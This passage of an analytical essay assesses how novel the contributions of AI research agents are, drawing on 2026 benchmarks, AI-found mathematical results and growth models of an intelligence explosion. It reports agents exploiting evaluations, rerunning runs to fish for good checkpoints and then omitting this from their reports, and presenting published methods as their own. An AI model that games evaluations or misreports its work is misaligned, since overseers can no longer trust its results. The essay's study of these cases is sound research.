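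One task that the team wrote but didn't use suggests how much room there was for invention. The agent has to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The network, the tokenizer and the training program are all fixed except for ten settings. The agent can't submit a new kind of attention layer or optimizer, so an invention would have to be a new way to choose, trim or order text. If the tasks that were used are similar, the zero applies to a narrower kind of research than "AI research" suggests.

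### How much a count of zero rules out

The true rate of inventions could be somewhat above zero even if a sample contains none. If a share p of all submissions were inventions, the chance of finding none among 540 independent submissions would be (1 − p)⁵⁴⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, the usual upper limit on the rate when the count is zero.

The 540 submissions aren't independent, though, because about 67 of them come from each task, and a task that allows no invention by one model probably allows none by the next. A standard formula gives the number of independent submissions that would carry the same information:

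effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of submissions, m is the number per task, and ρ is the correlation between submissions to the same task. Nobody has measured ρ for inventions, but even a value of 0.05 would make the 540 submissions equivalent to about 125 independent ones and raise the upper limit to 2.4%. For a claim about research tasks in general, the sample is eight tasks. Although there were no inventions on any of the eight, a similar study could still find one on as many as 31% of such tasks.

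All of these limits assume that the labeling model can identify inventions. It never used the label in more than 2,000 attempts, so it raised no false alarms. But Jaffe and Sherburn report no comparison with human labels, and if the model misses half of all inventions, the limits double. A model with 100 turns to search the web can find a precedent for nearly anything. Even Muon might count only as Modified, because it has roots in a draft paper. A good check would be to give the labeling model famous inventions along with only the literature that preceded them.

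The absence of inventions among the experts is much less informative because there were only 25 expert submissions. The true rate could be as high as about 11%. If one expert submission in twenty were an invention, a sample of that size would still contain none 28% of the time. So the study doesn't show whether experts invent more often than models on these tasks, only that neither group does it often.

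Cost further complicates the comparison. A run by Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, cost $282 on average, and an expert's run cost $9,123 including salary, about 32 times as much. If experts invented something in 5% of runs, the model would need to do so in about 0.16% of its runs to produce as many inventions per dollar. The 540 submissions are far too few to rule out a rate that low.

### Three novel solutions out of 252

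*Beyond Final Scores* (August 2026) covers more tasks and finds a rate slightly above zero. The study ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks and kept each model's best solution per task, for a total of 252. Claude Opus 4.8 read the code changes, edit history and agent's journal for each solution and assigned it to one of eight categories.

Stacking several known techniques was the largest category for every model and accounted for 111 solutions (44.0%) overall. Another 6.3% exploited the evaluation. The team counted only three solutions (1.2%) as novel after reviewing the candidates by hand. The remaining 122 solutions fell into five categories: tuned settings, changes to the data or training signal, swaps of one textbook algorithm for another, answers found by search and written directly into the code, and "other".

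The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, none of which had the highest overall score. GLM combined two known ways of building circuits to make one that compares numbers without using any spare working bits. Kimi's solution predicts the next frame of a video by estimating how things are moving, shifting the previous frame accordingly and correcting the remaining errors. LongCat had to ruin an image-recognition network by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored weights. It found a few bits that the whole network depends on, in the layers that rescale values.

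According to the team, none of these contains a new technical component. They are novel because they use familiar components in a way that the standard approaches to the task don't suggest. By Jaffe and Sherburn's definitions, all three might be Composed or Modified. The rubric in *Beyond Final Scores* also counts a method borrowed from another field as novel, such as a logic solver used on a problem that people normally solve with gradients. In TasteVal, a borrowed method used as published can't be an invention. The 1.2% and the 0% therefore don't conflict, and they don't show that one group of agents was more inventive than the other.

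For three out of 252, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 3.4%. Clustering widens the interval less here because each task contributes only seven solutions, so the same correlation of 0.05 raises the upper end to only about 4%.

The judge was also strict. The team instructed it, "When uncertain, default to the trivial-form category", because they considered it worse to call standard work novel than to miss something new. They then reviewed only the candidates that the judge had labeled novel. These choices guard well against false positives but not against missed cases. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of the 249 other solutions, five more would be novel, and the rate would be 3.2%. Manually checking 50 or 100 rejected solutions would have given some idea of how likely that is.

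The team gave the judge no worked example of a novel solution, since a single example might bias it toward one pattern, such as finding a critical bit. But the rubric's list of signs of novelty includes turning a bit-flip attack into an analysis of which weight makes the network collapse, which nearly describes LongCat's solution. The solution may well deserve its label, but the judge had more help recognizing it than recognizing the other two.

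Only seven of the 36 tasks involve developing models. The others include speeding up databases, writing code for graphics processors and solving puzzles, so even a precise rate from this study would be only weak evidence about AI research. Keeping the best of three runs may also remove some novel attempts, because an unfamiliar method that scored slightly worse than a stack of standard ones would be discarded before anyone judged its novelty.

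### Proposals that agents made and didn't use

*AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) records both the changes that agents proposed and the ones they adopted, so it shows what they rejected, which a study of final submissions can't. The agents supervise reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for good ones and adjusts its weights accordingly. Four agents watch the training run for trouble. When they find some, three others propose changes, criticize each other's proposals and vote, and a final agent decides whether to apply the winning proposal. In one run, agents using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol supervised the training of a small model in mathematics. They made 131 proposals and adopted 20 changes.

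| Kind of change | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning settings | 12 | 9 |
| Repairing the grader or the data | 110 | 10 |
| Adding a term to the reward | 5 | 1 |
| Adding diagnostic measurements | 1 | 0 |
| Redesigning the learning rule | 3 | 0 |

The columns don't give exact adoption rates, because the agents merged some proposals before applying them. Even so, the mix changed a lot between proposal and adoption, with tuning rising from 9% of the proposals to 45% of the adopted changes.

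All three redesigns would have changed which parts of the model's output drive its learning, or how strongly. One failed local checks, which showed that it was sensitive to how the software packs texts together and had no effect in some conditions. The agents dropped the other two because both would have required a restart, and a small change to an existing setting might achieve something similar. A careful human researcher might have made the same decisions halfway through an expensive run.

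Tang and colleagues conclude that current agents struggle to develop an algorithmic idea into an experiment worth running. That may be true, but three proposed redesigns are too few to show it. If the agents had adopted redesigns at the overall rate of 20 in 131, they would have adopted none of the three 61% of the time. The small number of redesign proposals is better evidence, but it comes from a single run in which the system intervened mainly when something looked wrong, and agents looking for faults will naturally suggest repairs.

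With the repairs, the supervised model answered 66.67% of questions correctly on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 46.67% for a model trained with the original recipe throughout. Both models were trained with the same learning rule. Much of the repair work was mundane, such as correcting reference answers and fixing a grader that matched multiple-choice answers to the wrong options.

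### Changes to how a model learns

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents directly for better training algorithms. In each attempt, an agent had four hours to improve one of ten research programs, each of which trains or modifies a model in a different way. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to twelve hours and measured the resulting model with a test that the agent could not run. A score of 0.1 means the agent's version matched the original program, and 1.0 is the theoretical optimum. The average score was 0.166, and 124 of the 290 attempts made the program worse.

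A language model then sorted the changes in 263 submissions into two groups. Some changes affect only the training run, such as its length, its settings, which saved version of the model to keep and how many weights to train. Others affect how the model learns, through the loss, the update rule, the training data or the signals that indicate correct outputs. In 141 submissions (54%), every change affected only the training run. The other 122 (46%) changed how the model learns, usually along with some settings. A third of all submissions changed the loss, and a quarter added a new training signal.

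Submissions that changed how the model learns had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Part of the gap comes from one task where a single idea worked extremely well, but without that task the averages are still 0.182 and 0.128. As Chi and colleagues point out, the better models were also more likely to change how learning works, so the gap may partly reflect the models' ability.

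Agents made such changes more often when they had more time to reason, with the share rising from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 64% at the highest. The increase wasn't steady (39% at the second-lowest setting and 33% at the next), and only the OpenAI models offered the lowest setting, so the endpoints compare somewhat different groups. Still, the pattern suggests that an agent's mix of changes depends partly on how much it reasons. A study that uses a low setting could easily underestimate how often a model attempts deeper changes.

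An agent can change how a model learns by using an existing method. In one task, the original program uses reinforcement learning to train a model to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Several agents replaced this with imitation learning. They generated puzzles, labeled each position with its best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. The resulting models solved every test puzzle, compared with 17% for the original program. Under the five-step rule, this change is radical because the model learns on a different principle and from a component the original program lacked. But imitation learning is an old idea, and one agent used a well-known version called DAgger.

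Another task starts with a program that removes 70% of a model's weights in a single pass. One agent used a different rule to choose and adjust the remaining weights, then trained the smaller model in two added stages to copy the original. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 53.4 to about 13. The added stages make this at least an architectural innovation, but it would probably count as Composed in TasteVal, where a new combination of published components isn't an invention.

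So agents can produce radical and architectural changes without inventing anything. Despite the zero in TasteVal, a grader using the management typology might find changes there that aren't incremental, and would certainly find some in Chi and colleagues' collection.

### Agents that rewrite agents

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, had one of its agents improve another's code. The first agent proposes a rewrite, the rewritten agent attempts a fixed set of tasks on a fixed budget, and the rewrite is kept only if its results on hidden data beat the best so far. The rewrites change only the code around the underlying language models, such as the code that decides which earlier solution to work on next.

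In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the average grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. One repeat run kept two rewrites and another kept four. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four other sets of tasks, so the gain wasn't just luck in picking the highest of 99 noisy grades.

The seven rewrites include a new search policy and ways to compress and manage the agent's memory. The new search policy sounds modular, since it picks the next solution by a different principle but passes the choice along as before. A memory system that feeds summaries to parts that used to read the full history sounds architectural. These classifications are guesses based on brief descriptions. Srikanth and colleagues emphasize performance and generalization over where each idea came from. The starting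 agent was a pared-down version of an older one, and its very simple search policy always worked on the highest-scoring solution. Some of the gain may therefore have come from improvements already familiar to people who build such agents.

### Agents on the speedrun

Prime Intellect's speedrun agents, which worked under narrow rules, were also better at combining known methods than at finding new ones. Critics called Karpathy's loop a form of AutoML, and a comparison with standard automatic tuning methods supports them. According to Chi and colleagues' summary of the comparison, the agent's edits behaved like a search over settings, and two of the standard methods outperformed the agent.

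METR's July 2026 note on the "expenditure horizon", which uses the speedrun as its example, concerns how much improvement agents and people achieve for their cost. Jaffe and Sherburn cite it as evidence that agents are approaching experts' cost-effectiveness on such tasks. But an agent can be cost-effective with small adjustments alone, so this result doesn't help much in determining the mix of types of change agents make.

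### Mapping the classes onto the four types

None of these studies uses the management typology, so their percentages don't convert into shares of its four types. A few of their classes match one type fairly well, but most could contain several, because they describe where an idea came from, which part of the program changed or how the agent found the answer.

Grading the submissions again could give the actual share of each kind of change. Chi and colleagues have released all the submissions they scored. At twenty minutes each, one rater would need about 88 hours to grade the 263 classified submissions with the five-step rule. Raters would first have to write a separate list of components for each of the ten programs. The results would have no human comparison unless experts attempted the same tasks.

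Until then, the table gives the closest match for each class. It follows the earlier convention that an added component counts as a changed linkage.

| Study | Class | Closest type | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Tuned | Incremental | Choosing a different standard optimizer can be modular |
| | Composed | None | A published part can replace an old one, add a linkage or do both |
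| | Modified | None | A part's structure can change while its principle stays the same |
| | Invented | None | A new part may fit the old linkages, as Muon mostly did |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | Tuned settings | Incremental | |
| | Data or training signal | None | Includes both more data and new reward logic |
| | Algorithm swap | Modular | The new algorithm may need information that the old one didn't |
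| | Stacked techniques | None | Each technique needs its own grade |
| | Searched and hardcoded answer | None | Describes how the agent found the solution |
| | Evaluation exploit | None | Doesn't improve the system |
| | Novel approach | None | Depends on what practitioners would expect |
| | Other | None | Includes unfinished and unclassifiable work |
| Tang and colleagues | Tuning, and repairs to the grader or data | Incremental | A repair can add a new check that other parts rely on |
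| | Added reward term | Architectural | Incremental if the reward function is a single component |
| | Added diagnostics | None | Only records what the training run is doing |
| | New learning rule | Modular | Radical if the rule also needs new inputs |
| Chi and colleagues | Changes to the run only | Incremental | Choosing a saved model by its test score can add a linkage |
| | New update rule | Modular | Radical if it also changes what the parts exchange |
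| | New training signal | Architectural | Radical if the model also learns on a new principle, as in Sokoban |
| | Changed loss or data | None | Ranges from a new weight on an old term to a new objective |

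## Attempts by AI systems at open-ended discovery

The graded tasks rewarded higher scores, so agents had little reason to risk an untested idea. Two studies from 2026 tested directly whether agents could come up with new ideas. Agents had to invent a training method in one and work from the research questions of two unpublished papers in the other, and they failed at both. In the same year, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, which suggests they can make new discoveries. A shortage of ideas may not be the main reason they failed in the two studies but not in mathematics.

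### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can match an improvement that people discovered recently and that the agent has never read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round. The discovery to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, test them and decide when to stop.

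On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and counted only the part within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Going by the models' own reports, however, a reader would probably have counted two inventions. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method several chances to look good. If a method does nothing, the best of ten runs will still beat the average run by about 1.5 standard deviations. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but then mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report omitted its reruns entirely. Both reports also explained their mechanisms at length,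 although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

SDPO is a demanding standard because Epoch AI chose it after it had worked. Nobody gave several human teams the same 3,000 GPU-hours and asked each for a new method, and most might have failed too. Under the five-step rule, SDPO may also be an architectural innovation rather than a radical one, because it connects an older idea, training a model to imitate another model's outputs, to a new source of feedback.

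The models also struggled when they knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and both showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when given the paper's text. At least part of the gap therefore comes from difficulty carrying out an idea, which a test of novelty would not measure.

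### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, had it write its own paper, and asked the original authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the question.

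For each of two questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and a separate budget for experiments. The first question was whether one can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the model less accurate, but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

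The agents did all the engineering and had no help on the research itself. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

| Criterion (out of 4) | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 2 |
| Significance | 2 | 2 |
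| Originality | 3 | 2 |

The first paper scored highest on originality. Its reviewer, David Africa, thought the approach seemed new, though it built mainly on earlier work. Africa objected that the agent had picked five traits by hand, measured them partly by counting words typical of each trait, and written a paper too dense to follow. The TabPFN paper did worse on originality. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, found that the proposed alarm was either identical to a published method or a fraction of another one. Nguyen also said the agent made a "huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could.

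The agents' first ideas were better than their papers. Both authors said that the early hypotheses resembled their own initial approaches. But each agent started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when it failed. If a test that small would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that trusts it will abandon a correct idea 70% of the time. Because the agent tries its most ambitious idea first, it will tend to end up with a dull one. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Africa noticed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

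Both agents added caveats rather than starting over, although their own automated reviewers never accepted a draft and both had spent less than half their language model budget. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same problems appeared. That agent did find a realistic dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

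Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These are good reasons for others to repeat the study, but the reviewers' complaints about data and reasoning are specific enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections.

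### Points at unit distance

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, when they make two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, a suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls slowly toward 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

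An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026. For the conjecture's usual form, this means that some arrangements keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, however large n gets. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the disproof stands out because the mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed the conjecture among the ten most important Erdős problems shortly before the model resolved it. Because the ranking came before the result, it is good evidence of impact, but it doesn't show whether the disproof needed a new idea.

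### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. Such a map can be undone near every point, meaning that nearby inputs always give different outputs, when a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. The conjecture was that every map meeting this condition can also be undone as a whole.

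In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions in a casual post on X. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Alpöge had found it using Fable 5. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place. Its first coordinate is

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

This equals −1/4 at (0, 0, −1/4) and −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 at (1, −3/2, 13/2). The other two output coordinates are zero at both points, so the map sends both points to the same place and can't be undone.

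Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Terence Tao considers it highly unlikely that anyone could find the map by brute force. For a typical map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients would have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, but a polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

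Mathematicians later worked out why the map exists. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. One can then restrict the pairs using the resultant, a classical test of whether two polynomials share a root, so that the multiplication can be undone near every pair. Finally, one chooses a slice of the remaining space that turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao calls this a miracle and has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

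People posed the question and announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

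The third result concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Faster methods reduce the exponent, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) it could not fall below cn, for some constant c greater than zero.

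OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from smaller factors, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c, but the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and still 1/2 for 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

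Anthropic had found its own refutation ten days before OpenAI's announcement. According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof.

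### Grading novelty and impact

The table gives rough grades for the five attempts. The audience for novelty is experts in each field on the day of the result.

| Attempt | Novelty | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Training method (Sol's version) | Low: draws on earlier methods | Small: 15% of SDPO's gains |
| Two shadow papers | Low to moderate | Low |
| Unit distance disproof | New answer; the verification doesn't settle how new the method is | High in geometry |
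| Jacobian counterexample | New answer and new construction from classical parts | High in algebra |
| ETH refutation | New answer and new algorithm; how new its principles are is less clear | High in theory, none in practice |

The ETH refutation affects theorists more than engineers. Researchers had used ETH and its stronger version to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments now rest on a false premise, although their conclusions may still be true. For a theorist who specializes in such arguments, the result resembles one of Tushman and Anderson's competence-destroying changes. Engineers who solve logic problems in practice can ignore it. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm behind the refutation will never beat the standard practical method.

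The Jacobian counterexample is harder to classify because it overturned a belief using known methods. Under the five-step rule, this does not count as radical. If the components are classical objects such as resultants and polynomial multiplication, the counterexample is architectural, because it connects them in a new way without changing their principles. The surprise it caused relates to its impact, not its type of innovation. Someone using "radical" in Dewar and Dutton's sense of new knowledge could reasonably disagree, since the counterexample contains a fact that contradicts what most experts believed.

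The architectural grade is tentative for two reasons. First, the typology compares a changed system with a starting one, and a counterexample has no obvious starting system. Second, Tao's explanation came after the discovery, and Fable may have reached the map by another route. Explaining a strange construction in familiar terms makes it look less novel than it was, just as a well-known optimizer comes to seem obvious.

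The ETH algorithm is even harder to classify. Anthropic lists 92 references, including works on satisfiability, the complexity of multiplying arrays of numbers, and octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Uzzi and colleagues measured this kind of distant pairing, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm uses a new principle. A complexity theorist could now determine whether it does by studying the simpler proofs.

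A proof from OpenAI's large release of October 6 was even harder to grade when it appeared. It concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, at first found much of this one unclear, with "lots of name dropping of previous work" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). At that point people understood almost none of the proofs in the release. Even if a computer has certified a proof, only people who understand it can say which of its ideas are new.

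Experts disagree about how much AI systems can invent. On November 4, Fortnow wrote that settling P versus NP, the most famous problem in complexity theory, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI proved on the same day that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the problem that theorists had long regarded as a warm-up for it (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). OpenAI then proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). Fortnow still told readers not to expect P versus NP to be settled soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).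 But these results make it less plausible that AI systems only apply existing techniques.

### Rediscoveries

InnovationEval would have given full credit to an agent that reinvented SDPO, although the field already had it. This makes sense because the test measures ability, and an agent that finds a good method without having seen it can presumably find others that nobody has seen. The same rediscovery would add nothing to a count of what agents have contributed to the field. Garcia and Calantone ask whom an innovation is new to, and recording the answer lets a grader handle both cases.

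It is hard to show that an agent didn't already know what it appears to have discovered. Astra never named SDPO in its report, and Epoch AI detected that it knew the method partly because Astra had searched the starting code for "SDPO". A model that remembered the method but not its name would have left less evidence. Tests based on published papers also soon stop being useful, because the next generation of models will probably have been trained on those papers. Unpublished papers avoid this problem for a while. When the shadow agents proposed hypotheses similar to the researchers' early ones, they couldn't have copied them from the papers. Those proposals deserve some credit as rediscovery, though they may have been the natural first ideas to try.

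The TabPFN alarm is different because the agent had web access and presented something close to published methods as its own contribution. A grader should treat this as a failure to search the literature properly, as they would for a human researcher.

Two systems can also reach the same new result independently, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did with ETH. The coincidence suggests that any strong enough system trained on the existing literature could by then have found the solution. It doesn't make either result less novel.

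### Cheap checking

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that a computer can check mathematics exactly and with little effort, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts and still recognize a good one. Ramos and colleagues date their formal verification of the Jacobian counterexample to the day of the announcement, and others posted verifications the same day. When Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

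A new training method has no such test. Each trial takes hours of computing, and the results are noisy enough that rerunning the same method can look like an improvement. For a research paper, even the standard for success is a matter of judgment. The shadow agents had automated reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the automated reviewers would have recognized a good one.

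However, quick checking can't be the whole explanation. The NanoGPT speedrun and similar contests also have quick automatic tests, and in August METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series of optimization records it had collected. One of the seven was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which six improvements after 2010 had lowered by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large. Progress in that series requires a proof and no experiments, unlike in most of the others. Exact checking may therefore matter more than quick checking, or it may matter that a model can work through a proof by reasoning alone. METR's data also don't cover the models released in the autumn.

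### Models, budgets and publicity

Some of the contrast arises because unreleased internal models produced the unit distance and ETH results, while the tests of AI research used models that anyone could buy. But the Jacobian counterexample came from Fable 5, which gained nothing on InnovationEval. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, which is why Kirgis and colleagues didn't use it. If those limits applied during InnovationEval, Fable 5's result understates what the model could do.

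The amount of computing is a weaker explanation, at least for the one case with a published figure. Even at $100 per million tokens, the 14 million output tokens behind Anthropic's algorithm would cost $1,400, close to the $1,130 and $1,235 that the shadow agents spent. This comparison leaves out input tokens and any failed attempts. Experiments may be a tighter limit, since those in the two original papers used far more GPU-hours than the agents did.

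OpenAI's October release covered 372 solved problems, but *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have failed on more than 3,300. If agents also succeeded at 10% of open-ended questions in AI research, they would fail on all three of the questions described above about 73% of the time. The problems aren't comparable in difficulty, but three failures are too few to show that agents are worse at AI research than at mathematics.

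People also chose the mathematical problems. METR lists several cases where the prompt contained no expertise. In one, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. METR warns that such prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. A famous conjecture is already a well-chosen problem, because generations of mathematicians have made it precise and agreed that it matters. The shadow agents, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

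Laboratories' choices about what to publish may also bias the comparison in the other direction. A laboratory gains prestige by publishing a proof, but it benefits more from keeping a better training method secret. METR considers it quite plausible that laboratories are making such discoveries at an increasing rate without disclosing them. If so, the public record would show many new ideas in mathematics and few in AI research even if the same models were equally good at both.

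## Whether an intelligence explosion needs radical innovation

Most growth models can't show whether an intelligence explosion could still happen if research agents produced few new ideas about how to build AI. These models describe the state of AI software with a single number, and a thousand small adjustments can raise that number as much as one new design can.

### Growth with a single number

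The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that when A doubles, a developer needs half as much computation to train a model of a given ability. Let R be the amount of research effort. Then, apart from a constant,

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the rate of progress, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

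While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. AI systems that could do all the research would change this, because better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes A^(λ − β). Growth then speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1, stays steady if it equals 1, and slows down if it is less than 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get an equivalent condition by adding up feedback loops. A 1% rise in A changes the amount of improvement per month by 1 − β percent directly, and the better AI researchers add another λ percent. If the total is more than 1%, the acceleration sustains itself. They point out that Good was therefore too quick to say that there would unquestionably be an explosion once machines could design better machines. If the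 difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, progress slows even with machines doing all the work.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine that each AI researcher writes one paper a month and that each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

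| Doubling | AI researchers | Slowing case: papers | Months | Accelerating case: papers | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the slowing case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, so λ/β is about 0.63. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many, so the ratio is about 1.7. If the accelerating case continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so physical limits would have to stop it before then.

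Eth and Davidson think the real ratio is probably above 1. They rely mainly on Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, which is 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). For other kinds of software, the central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Innovation type could affect β, even though the equation has no term for it. The estimates come from fields where people invented new methods as well as refining old ones. If agents could only refine existing methods, they would presumably find further improvements harder to make than those people did. If that made β 50% higher, a ratio of 1.4 would fall to 0.93, turning an explosion into a slowdown. Nobody has measured β for agents working alone.

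### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, replace the single number with two. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents pick faster but can reach only the low ones. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the equation above,

apples left = h·e^(−p·x − a·y) + (1 − h)·e^(−p·x)

h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and p and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term is the low apples still on the tree, and the second is the high ones.

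Suppose that half the apples are low and that a dollar spent on agents finds the low ones ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. The best plan is to spend everything on agents until they have picked eight-ninths of the low apples, which is 44% of all the apples. After that, the next dollar does more good if it is spent on people.

In the spring of 2026, Cunningham and Shetty thought that agents could advance a well-studied program by as much as a professional would in between a week and a month (they give both figures). Running a second agent of the same kind would add little because it could find only the same improvements. Each new generation of agents therefore brings a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. In models based on Jones's equation, by contrast, better AI speeds up progress permanently. The difference would be hard to see from outside because companies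 release models so often that the jumps would blur together.

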